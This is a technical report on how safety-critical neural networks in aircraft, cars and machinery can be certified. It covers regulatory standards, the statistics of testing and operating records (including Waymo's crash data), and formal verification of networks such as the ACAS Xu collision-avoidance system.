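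They examined 23 further objectives. They met 14 directly, covered 4 by testing the trained model instead of the final program, and justified 5, including traceability and coverage, the obstacles they had started with, by pointing to the two networks and the monitor. The architecture may reduce the harm from an undetected error, but it does not provide the missing evidence about either network. The step also conflicts with EASA's position, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, that a learned component does not get a lower level for being part of a larger system.

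The team treats the trained network itself as the low-level requirements, which changes the meaning of one of the objectives it met. Showing that the program complies with its low-level requirements now means checking that the installed program computes the same outputs as the trained network. This check can find a faulty conversion, but a correctly converted network will pass even if it has learned the wrong thing.

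The team also based the monitor's threshold on availability rather than safety. They measured how much the two networks' boxes overlapped, on a scale where 1 means identical boxes, and set the minimum at 0.32 so that the system would stay available more than 95% of the time. They did not measure how often both networks make the same mistake, which the monitor cannot catch.

### Where aviation's rules stand in December 2026

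No rule or joint standard for learned components in aircraft is final yet. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA's summary, it contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act and is meant to maintain aviation's current level of safety. AVweb reported on 10 September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A further proposal, for which Unmanned Airspace had given a date of 2026, will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

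The third issue of the concept paper is also still a proposal. EASA released it on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and systems that work with little or no human supervision. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) acknowledged that the behaviour of learned systems may be difficult to describe fully through requirements passed down from the system. The agency asks instead for evidence about the data, the learning process and the performance within a declared domain.

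Engineers and regulators have been writing a joint standard since 2019, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the two standards bodies, gave June 2026 as the target for publication and reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, due on 31 December. The first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, and only up to level C.

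The US regulator, the FAA, has started with individual products. A company proposes how it will show that its learned component meets the existing rules, and the FAA records the agreed method in an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, describe a level D Collins function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. The FAA approved the issue paper for this function.

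This is an easier case than recognizing a sign or a pedestrian. The older algorithm can presumably supply the right answer for any flight the developer wants to test, so the developer can make the data as dense as they like and label it using a known calculation. The approval is good evidence that regulators can accept training data as part of a specification when the data is backed by something better, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so for perception. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's repository, still recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

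### Cars and machinery

The rules for cars rely less on prior approval by an authority. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the emergency braking rule requires tests of the finished product but does not regulate how the software is built or trained. International standards cover development, and several apply to the same car.

| Document | What it asks for | Failure rates |
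|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Protection against faults in electronics and software, with more rigour at higher risk levels | Limits for random hardware failures, down to 10⁻⁸ per hour; none for software |
| ISO 21448 | Protection against hazards that arise although nothing is broken, such as a camera blinded by the sun | The developer sets and justifies an acceptance criterion |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements, data management and an assurance argument for AI in road vehicles | No universal figure; targets come from the vehicle's safety requirements |
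| UL 4600 | A safety case for an autonomous vehicle, with independent assessment and monitoring in use | The developer chooses and defends its own measures |
| ISO/IEC 22440 | Functional safety for systems that contain AI, in industry generally | Builds on standards with hourly limits for safety functions; no ready-made rate for a network |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Safety requirements for machines, with outside assessment of certain learned safety components | None |

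ISO 26262 covers faults in the emergency brake, such as a broken radar or a programming error in the module that decides whether to brake. But a network may miss a person in a wheelchair even though the hardware works and the program computes exactly what it should. ISO 21448 covers such shortcomings. It classifies driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer's task is to make the hazardous ones rarer, including those not yet discovered. The developer might use the accident rate of human drivers as its criterion and calculate from it how much testing to do.

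ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, connects these two standards to the training of a network, and much of it resembles learning assurance. It is a "publicly available specification", which requires less agreement than a full international standard. UL 4600 gives developers more freedom in their methods. It lists many topics that their safety case must address but sets no fixed tests to pass.

None of the four car documents states what failure rate a developer can claim after completing its steps. A developer who satisfies ISO 26262 at its highest level, D, may claim that random hardware failures violate a safety goal less than once in a hundred million hours, but may not claim the same rate for the network running on that hardware. Pai's derivation fills a similar gap in aviation, where the guidelines deliberately omit failure probabilities for software. Pai found that earlier work on pedestrian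 detection had proposed performance targets without fully explaining how they followed from the safety objectives.

For machinery, ISO/IEC 22440 is meant to turn the guidance in a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, into requirements. That report sorts AI components into three groups: those for which existing safety standards are enough, those for which additional methods can close the gap, and those for which no suitable methods exist. A pedestrian detector on a warehouse robot would fall into the second group at best. The existing standards allow safety functions with dangerous failure rates as low as 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁹ per hour, but those rates are calculated for random hardware failures, and software is accepted on the basis of the methods used to develop it.

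The EU Machinery Regulation is already law and applies from January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. It also requires machines with such behaviour to stay within their defined task and space, and to record data on safety-related decisions. The phrase "self-evolving" fits a machine that keeps learning after sale better than one with frozen parameters, so developers of frozen networks cannot easily tell from the text alone whether they need the assessment.

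### Does a good process show a correct result?

A developer can follow every step of learning assurance and still produce a network that misses pedestrians. DO-178C has the same limitation, since it also prescribes a process and provides no basis for claiming a failure rate for software. But a reviewer of conventional code can trace each requirement to the code that implements it. With a trained network, the reviewer can find poor data or careless testing, but can judge the network itself only by its results.

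Bezzecchi and colleagues report the FAA's concern that the draft joint standard emphasises the development process over the finished component. The FAA wants requirements and evidence on properties of the deployed network, such as its expected error, the statistical confidence in that figure, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and its behaviour outside the intended domain. SAE International and EUROCAE describe the draft as performance-based, with limits on acceptable error. They also say that a deployed model is qualified if it is correct and not qualified otherwise, but for a network that may miss one image in ten, "correct" can only mean that it meets its statistical target.

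The airport-sign study shows that a team can meet the objectives of level D with weak test evidence. The team kept adding training images and correcting faults until the network reached the required score on the test data. Each round made the test less independent, because its failures guided the next round of training. The team then used the real images for further training, so those images could no longer independently test the retrained network. With about 200 test images in all, the score of 99% is also weak evidence about airports outside the data. These limits may not matter much for a system that reads signs to a pilot who can see them.

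Good results are also hard to interpret without a good process. When the airport-sign network at first did badly in tests, the team traced the most common failures to conditions with too few training images and to misplaced boxes in the labels. An outsider who saw only the score would not have known whether the network or the labels were at fault. Unlike a pure process standard, the US braking rule tests the real car, but a network could pass every track test and still miss people who look different from the mannequins.

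Learning assurance is therefore best understood as a way to make test results believable. Checks on the labels, the domain and the separation of the data justify using the miss rate measured in tests as an estimate of the miss rate in real use. They cannot lower the rate or make the estimate more precise than the amount of test data allows. This limitation matters little for Pai's alert, with its limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, or for the runway detector, which its developers placed at level C with a limit of 10⁻⁴ failures per approach. But for a function whose failure could destroy an aircraft, the limit is 10⁻⁹ per hour, and neither EASA nor the drafters of the joint standard yet accept a development process and tests as sufficient evidence.

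## How much can testing and operating experience show?

A developer who cannot prove a network correct or check it part by part can still run it and count its failures. The developer doesn't need to define a pedestrian or understand the parameters to do this, and the method works equally well for the four-module brake and the single network. But showing that failures are very rare requires an enormous amount of testing or operation.

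### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose a system fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent. The probability that it passes all *n* tests is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the developer needs a clean record that a system with rate *p* would have had only a 5% chance of producing. Setting the expression above to 0.05 gives

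$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The same formula works for hours or miles. Showing that a system fails at most once in a thousand tests takes 3,000 tests without a failure, and showing that it fails at most once in a million takes three million.

Showing with 95% confidence that software meets the airliner limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour would take three billion hours of operation without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would need 340 years. On American roads, about 40,000 people a year die in some 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 12.5 deaths per billion miles. To show with the same confidence that its self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, a company would need to drive them 240 million miles without a death. Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, made this argument about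 critical software in 1993, and Kalra and Paddock applied it to self-driving cars in 2016.

The car would also have to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A car with the same death rate as the average human driver would complete the 240 million miles without a death only 5% of the time, while a car with a tenth of that rate would do so 74% of the time. The test could still support the claim after one death, but the requirement would rise from 3/*p* to 4.7/*p*, and a second death would raise it to 6.3/*p*. Bloomfield and Rushby call the number of tests needed in the presence of failures "astronomical", which overstates these increases. The bigger problem is that developers usually change a system after it fails.

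If a system has run for *n* hours without a failure and nothing else is known about it, Bloomfield and Rushby estimate about a 50% chance that it will run for another *n* hours without one. This assumes that every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, which makes the chance of *t* more failure-free hours *n*/(*n* + *t*). A 95% chance of no failure in the next 1,000 hours therefore requires a record of 19,000 failure-free hours.

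### What makes a test count

The formula assumes that the developer draws the tests at random from the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. The US track tests for emergency brakes, for example, follow a fixed list of scenarios on dry pavement. A car that passes 3,000 of these tests can handle those scenarios reliably, but it may still fail more than once in a thousand encounters with real pedestrians.

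A person or program must also judge each outcome correctly. A serious crash is hard to overlook, but a detector that misses a person standing safely on the pavement usually causes no visible harm, so the failure may go unnoticed. If half of all failures go unnoticed, a clean record of *n* tests supports an upper limit on the failure probability no lower than 6/*n*.

The tests should be independent, so for a camera system it makes sense to count each whole encounter or drive, rather than each image, as one test.

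The system has to stay the same both while engineers collect test or operating data and afterwards. Even without an update, a program may slowly fill its memory, so that its thousandth hour of running differs from its first. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want engineers to analyse the software for such effects before extrapolating from any test.

Operating experience also predicts future performance only if operating conditions stay the same. The software that failed on Ariane 5 had flown on Ariane 4, but those flights gave no assurance that it would work on a different trajectory. Similarly, a car's record in Phoenix is weak evidence of how it will perform in snow.

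### After a software update

Strictly, an update resets the count of operating experience to zero, because the new version has no operating record. However, a developer of modular software can often keep the proofs of the modules that did not change.

For a retrained network, a developer can start from a simple inequality:

$$P(\text{new version fails}) \le P(\text{old version fails}) + P(\text{the two versions' outputs differ})$$

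The developer can estimate the last term by running both versions on recorded traffic, without labelling it. This works well if the versions almost never differ. But the two image classifiers that Yan and colleagues compared differed on 10.4% of images, and a term that size is far larger than any limit worth claiming. Recordings are also weaker evidence for a system that controls a car, because a different brake command would change what happens next, and the recording doesn't include those events.

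An update can also fail to fix the fault it was meant to fix. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars could pass school buses displaying flashing red lights. On 9 November 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the new software had fixed the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

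Updates can still be worthwhile. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps operating. In that case, the developer is improving the system faster than anyone can measure its safety.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The 50–50 prediction applies when nothing else is known about the system. Developers of aircraft software know a good deal about theirs, because they have reviewed it, traced it to requirements and perhaps proved parts of it. Conservative Bayesian inference combines that knowledge with a test record. It works as follows:

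1. An assessor examines how the developers built the system and states a probability θ that it has no faults that could cause the failure in question. This is the prior confidence.
2. With probability 1 − θ, the system does have such faults and fails at some unknown rate λ per hour.
3. The system runs for *n* hours without a failure. A faulty system would have managed this with probability *e*^(−λ*n*), so the clean record makes the faulty case less likely.
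4. The chance of *t* further clean hours is then

$$\frac{\theta + (1-\theta)\,e^{-\lambda(n+t)}}{\theta + (1-\theta)\,e^{-\lambda n}}$$

5. The assessor does not know λ, and so uses the value that makes this chance smallest. That choice is what makes the method conservative.

The worst case is an intermediate failure rate, because a high rate would probably have caused a failure in the first *n* hours and a very low one probably won't cause one in the next *t*. For 95% prior confidence and a prediction covering the next 10*n* hours, the worst case is a fault that causes a failure about once every 4*n* hours.

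| Next period | Chance of no failure, no prior information | 50% prior confidence, worst case | 95% prior confidence, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* hours | 50% | 83% | 98.7% |
| 10*n* hours | 9% | 60% | 96.4% |
| 100*n* hours | 1% | 52% | 95.3% |

Bloomfield and Rushby use the 95% case as their example and conclude that *n* hours without failure support a prediction of about 10*n* more. The table supports this, but most of the assurance comes from the prior. Before any testing, the chance of no failure was already at least 95% for a period of any length. The *n* hours of testing reduce the worst-case chance of a failure in the next 10*n* hours from 5% to 3.6%.

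So the result is only as reliable as the 95% prior, which is a judgement. The Praxis projects give it mixed support, since even Tokeneer had five defects in its core. The prior allows for defects, as long as none could cause the dangerous failure. But the faults that could cause it include mistakes in the specification, which a proof about code cannot exclude. MCAS did what its designers specified, so an assessor who had looked only at the code could have been wrongly 95% confident that it had no such faults.

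The tenfold gain also allows an argument that Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. An aircraft type may need assurance for a billion hours over its life, but only a few aircraft fly in the first year. If they will fly 100,000 hours in total, 10,000 test hours without a failure are enough, and ten copies running continuously can complete them in six weeks. The first year's flying then supports the claim for the second, when more aircraft are in service, and so on.

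Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to bootstrapping when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience. The table supports his objection, since without prior information each tenfold step would have a 9% chance of being completed without a failure. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Koopman accepts the method when there is a justified prior. He also notes that early users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider this ethical as long as the risk is tolerable in every period.

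### What could supply the prior for a network?

Construction evidence of the kind Praxis produced can give an assessor reason to think a program has no dangerous faults. But nobody can begin with 95% confidence that a pedestrian detector never fails, because its developers know that it does. The requirement for SMIRK's recogniser, for example, allows it to miss 7% of pedestrians.

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference to frozen networks and allows an assessor to start from a weaker prior, say 95% confidence that the failure probability is below some small number ε. This helps, but ε limits how confident the prediction can be. Even an assessor who was certain of that bound could guarantee only a probability of *e*^(−ε*t*) that the next *t* uses would be free of failure. If ε is one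 in ten thousand, that is 37% for 10,000 uses and practically zero for 100,000. Only a prior that allows for a failure probability of exactly zero, or very close to it, gives the large gains in the table.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that each stage of development could contribute to the prior. They divide a network's error into three parts. One is unavoidable because people label the same image differently, another comes from the choice of network design, and the third comes from imperfect training. They argue that developers should aim to reduce the last two to zero, just as developers of conventional software aim for a perfect program. However, the evidence of success differs. A proof tool lists the conditions it could not prove, while a training run that has stopped improving does not show how much error remains on inputs outside the data.

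A generalisation bound is meant to fill that gap. It is a theorem that limits how much worse a network can perform on new inputs than on its training examples. One of the simplest holds with 95% confidence:

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln 20}{2n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of independent training examples and *N* is the number of different networks that training could have produced. *N* matters because training selects a network that fits the examples, and the more networks there are to choose from, the more likely it is that one fits by luck. Ten million 32-bit parameters allow 2 to the power of 320 million networks, so ln *N* is about 222 million. With a million training images, the square root is about 10.5. The theorem then guarantees an error rate of at most 1,050%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%.

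Sharper theorems replace *N* with a measure of the trained network's complexity and can give much lower figures. But no bound that uses only the examples can get far below 1/*n*. If a fault affects one input in a billion, a million images will almost certainly not include such an input, so they cannot show whether the network has the fault. A separate test set avoids the problem with *N*, because the developer tests a single finished network, but a million test images without an error still support no limit lower than three in a million.

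Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, try to learn more from each example by estimating how often the network gives a wrong answer for slightly altered copies of it. Each tested image then represents a small neighbourhood of similar images. The researchers weight the results by the operational profile (how probable each neighbourhood is in real use) to get the probability of misclassifying a random input. The method depends on knowing that profile and on keeping each neighbourhood small enough that every image in it should have the same label. A rare kind of pedestrian who resembles nobody in the data would be outside every tested neighbourhood.

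When there is no more prior evidence to draw on, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to design the system so that less depends on the network. A developer who cannot do that has to rely on the operating record.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo's driving system has the largest published record of any learned system that operates without a human driver. The company reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

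| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

All four reductions are statistically significant for the areas combined. The last row represents about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number, but the reduction would still be 85% if the true average for such a fleet were nearly 9, the upper end of the 95% range. There were 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, 93% fewer than the expected 93.

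The results are less certain for single cities. Atlanta had no crashes with serious injuries, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and a system no safer than they are would have none about 15% of the time. The reduction also varies by type of crash. Injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, while rear-end injury crashes fell by 48%.

The human benchmark comes from police reports and official mileage estimates. Waymo limits it to passenger vehicles on surface streets and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also raises the benchmark for injuries, because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would still be 74%. Waymo could not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

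An independent study supports the direction of the result. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) read the crash descriptions in federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes in their sample, which included other companies' cars, met that standard or might have. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had, and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

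The judgements were subjective, and Teoh and colleagues call the method unsustainable as fleets grow. The results also differed between cities, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent standards for which crashes are reportable may explain the San Francisco figure. No one can repeat the study for other companies, because they do not publish their mileage.

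Critics also question the comparison with the average human driver. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that the human comparison group includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the result may mostly reflect the benefits of automatic emergency braking. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. The study does not separate sober, attentive drivers from the rest, and Waymo says that nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

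Koopman, quoted by Infobae, warns that such totals can serve as publicity and hide unusual failures. For example, local schools recorded 19 school bus violations in Austin and 6 in Atlanta, but both cities show a 100% reduction in crashes with serious injuries. A car that passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, so a dangerous fault can persist for a long time before it affects the crash statistics.

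Waymo says that it has not yet driven far enough for a significant result on deaths alone. At the national rate, about 3.4 deaths would be expected in 271 million miles of human driving. Waymo's distance is just above the 240 million miles that the formula requires if there are no deaths. But in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him, according to *Data*, an Arizona newspaper's report on the company's crashes. Waymo may well have done nothing wrong, but the death still counts because the comparison includes human drivers' crashes regardless of fault. With one death, the formula requires about 380 million miles.

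Waymo's mileage grew by about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, so it could reach that distance within a year. But supporting a claim to be a hundred times safer than human drivers would take 24 billion miles without a death, or 120 years at the same pace. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that even a tenfold reduction in deaths would be nowhere near enough for the German public.

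Aviation's limit is even harder to demonstrate. At an average of 30 miles per hour, 271 million miles takes about 9 million hours. Even that many hours without a failure would support an upper bound of only about 3 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, over 300 times the limit for airliners.

The record also combines every software version Waymo has used, because separating them would leave too few crashes for each. The combined record shows how the service as a whole has affected safety, but it is weaker evidence about the version now on the road. A version that stayed in service for three months at the present pace would cover about 50 million miles. That is enough to compare injury crashes, since human drivers would have nearly 190 over that distance, but not deaths, since they would cause only 0.6 at the national rate. Waymo uses a separate safety case to approve each new version, then uses the crash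 record to check that process.

The operational profile is also narrower than driving in general. Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites, a problem that the surface-street comparison could not have revealed. Human assistants also advise the cars remotely in difficult situations. The record therefore covers the whole service, including its sensors, maps and people, and cannot be used to derive a failure rate for any individual network.

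### Reliability by situation

A single rate can hide the conditions in which a system does badly. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk, and keep a separate count of successes and failures for each. With *r* successes and *s* failures, the estimated success rate is

$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate near one half when there is little data. If the data include only one truck on a foggy night and the detector missed it, the estimate for that situation is one third instead of zero. If the car assigns an 80% probability to rain, the method counts 0.8 of the observation as rain and 0.2 as dry weather. The developer then weights each situation's estimate by how often the situation occurs to get an overall rate.

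Herd and colleagues tried this on a standard object detector and a public set of driving images.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The overall detection rate looks precise because it is based on almost 25,000 people, many of them small or partly hidden. Only 22 of them appeared in fog at dawn or dusk, so the detection rate in those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 10% to 45%. Even the top of that range is well below the rate in clear daylight. A developer could collect more images of such fog or exclude it from the operational design domain.

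Separate estimates are also easier to reuse. A company that moves its cars to a foggier city may need to change only the weights.

The method cannot reduce the amount of testing needed to show a low failure rate. Suppose a developer runs *n* tests without a failure, divided equally among eight equally common situations. The *n*/8 tests in each situation support an upper limit of 24/*n* on the failure rate there, while all *n* tests together support a limit of 3/*n* on the average rate. The developer learns more about where the risk lies, but the limit for each situation is eight times as high as the limit for the average.

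The number of situations also grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions with two values each produce 1,024 situations, so this data set would have only about 24 people per situation. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this and other limits. The method assumes a constant failure rate within each situation, although pedestrians in dark clothing may be much harder to detect than others on the same night. It counts a missed person far away the same as one directly in front of the car. The overall estimate also omits conditions that nobody thought to define, however dangerous they are.

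## Can a trained network be proved to satisfy a requirement?

Even a very large number of tests can miss a rare fault, but a proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. A frozen network is a fixed formula, so a developer can choose a set of permitted inputs *X* and a set of acceptable outputs *A*, and try to prove that

$$f(x) \in A \quad \text{for all } x \in X$$

This is a contract like the one for the braking function, with *X* as the precondition and *A* as the postcondition. A program called a verifier searches *X* for a counterexample, which is an input that gives an unacceptable output. It either finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

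The developer must be able to write down *X* and *A*. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) calls it unrealistic to prove that a network recognises cats correctly, because nobody can define that task mathematically. But many narrower properties can be defined exactly. For example, a collision-avoidance network should advise a right turn if another aircraft approaches from the left.

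### A proof for two hidden neurons

Consider a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose *y* is a braking force, and the developer wants to prove that it is never negative.

The simplest method pushes the range of the inputs through the network one layer at a time. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does *h*₁. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so *h*₂ lies between 0 and 1. The output, *h*₁ − *h*₂, therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

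These interval bounds are correct but too loose to prove *y* ≥ 0. An output of −1 would require *h*₁ = 0, which happens only when both inputs are 0, and *h*₂ = 1, which happens only when *x*₁ = 1. These conditions cannot both hold, but treating the two neurons separately ignores that they share their inputs.

Better tools keep some of that information by bounding each neuron with a straight line instead of a constant. When *z* lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is never above (*z* + 1)/2. Since *h*₁ is exactly *x*₁ + *x*₂,

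$$y \ge x_1 + x_2 - \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} = \frac{x_1 + 3x_2 - 1}{2} \ge -\frac{1}{2}$$

This halves the error, but the bound is still below zero. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases, according to the sign of *x*₁ − *x*₂:

| Case | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂ | *x*₁ + *x*₂ | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 2*x*₂ |
| *x*₁ < *x*₂ | *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 0 | *x*₁ + *x*₂ |

In both cases *y* is a sum of numbers that cannot be negative, which proves the property.

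A verifier can also split the input region into small squares and calculate interval bounds for each. In this example that never completes the proof, because for a square of width *w* along the edge where *x*₂ = 0, the lower bound is at best −*w*, however small the square. Splitting on a neuron completes it in two cases because the formula is linear within each. Splitting inputs is useful for networks with few inputs, and most leading tools combine bounds with one or both kinds of splitting.

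Many tools look for a counterexample before they attempt a proof. They often search by gradient descent, adjusting the input instead of the parameters. If the developer had asked for *y* ≥ 0.1, the search would soon find that *y* = 0 when both inputs are 0.

### How hard the problem is in general

Every additional ReLU neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a verifier that avoids splitting most neurons into two cases. It gives each neuron two variables, for the values before and after the ReLU, and temporarily allows these to violate the ReLU function. It solves the linear equations between the layers, corrects the pairs that violate the function, and splits a neuron only after five corrections. In the paper's experiments, splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle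 the rest.

They also showed that exact verification is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but no known method always finds one, or rules it out, in time polynomial in the size of the network. 3-SAT, a known hard problem, asks whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together. One set of competition problems encodes random 3-SAT formulas as ReLU networks, and a verifier that handled every network quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

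The verifiers in use can face an exponential number of cases, and in practice they rely on bounds to eliminate most of them early. NP-completeness does not prove that verification must take exponential time.

### ACAS Xu: 45 networks in place of a table

The best-known example in network verification is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Every second, it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

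The developers calculated these decisions rather than writing them by hand. They built a probabilistic model of how two aircraft move and what the sensors can observe, used it to find the advice that best balances the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts, and stored the results in a table. Its entries depend on the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction and heading, both speeds, the time until the two aircraft are no longer separated vertically, and the previous advice.

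The table takes up over 2 gigabytes according to Katz and colleagues, and 4 gigabytes according to Pagetti (2023). Either size is large for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table. They rounded the time to a few values and trained a separate network for each combination of time and previous advice, 45 in total. Each network has five inputs, 300 ReLU neurons and about 13,000 parameters. It scores each of the five options, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. Together, the 45 networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

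Developers had tested the table-based system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. A network gives an answer at every point between the table's finite set of entries, and simulations cannot cover all of those points. Katz and colleagues therefore used Reluplex to check ten properties.

| Property, shortened | Networks | Result in 2017 | Time for settled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
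| 2. Similar situation: "clear" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. Intruder straight ahead: never "clear" | 42 each | All proved | 8 and 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
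| 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in other regions | 1 each | All proved | 50, 28 and 5.5 hours |

Verification found both kinds of counterexample, but the researchers had to decide whether the network or the property was wrong. For property 8, the network's output differed from the table's, and they planned to retrain the network. For property 2, they judged the networks' behaviour acceptable and the property too strict, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away.

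The tools have improved greatly since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 queries about these networks within the limit of 116 seconds per query, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Property 6, which took Reluplex 50 hours, and property 7, which it could not settle, now take less than two minutes each, partly because of faster hardware.

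### A version designed for certification

Ten properties cover only part of what the system must do. Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, object that the properties have no explicit link to the collision-avoidance standard and are not enough for certification. The paper instead uses the whole table as the specification.

They divide the space of situations into boxes whose corners are neighbouring table entries. In each box *l*, the network may give only advice that the table gives for that box:

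$$\text{decisions}_{\text{network}}(l) \subseteq \text{decisions}_{\text{table}}(l)$$

The design then works as follows:

1. The developers train the networks on the entire table and test them on it too. Overfitting is welcome, since the aim is to copy the table.
2. A fast verifier based on bounds checks every box, which took 14 to 16 minutes. Slower exact verifiers work through the boxes it could not settle, which took another 48 to 63 hours.
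3. The aircraft carries a list of the boxes that failed, along with the part of the table that covers them.
4. In flight, a checking module looks up the current situation. If it lies in a failed box, the system uses the table, and otherwise it uses the network.

The list of failed boxes took up 974 kilobytes for networks of the earlier design, but only about 4 kilobytes for each of two new designs. At 24 bytes per box, 4 kilobytes is roughly 170 boxes.

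The proof covers only part of the system. Damour and colleagues fixed the speeds of the two aircraft at 438 and 414 feet per second and considered only conflicts at the same height, which left 304,000 boxes to check. They argue that this is usually the worst case, but that argument does not prove the requirement holds at other speeds. The full space has about 36.8 billion boxes. Checking them at the same rate would take more than 600 years of computing, though newer verifiers running on many machines would need far less time.

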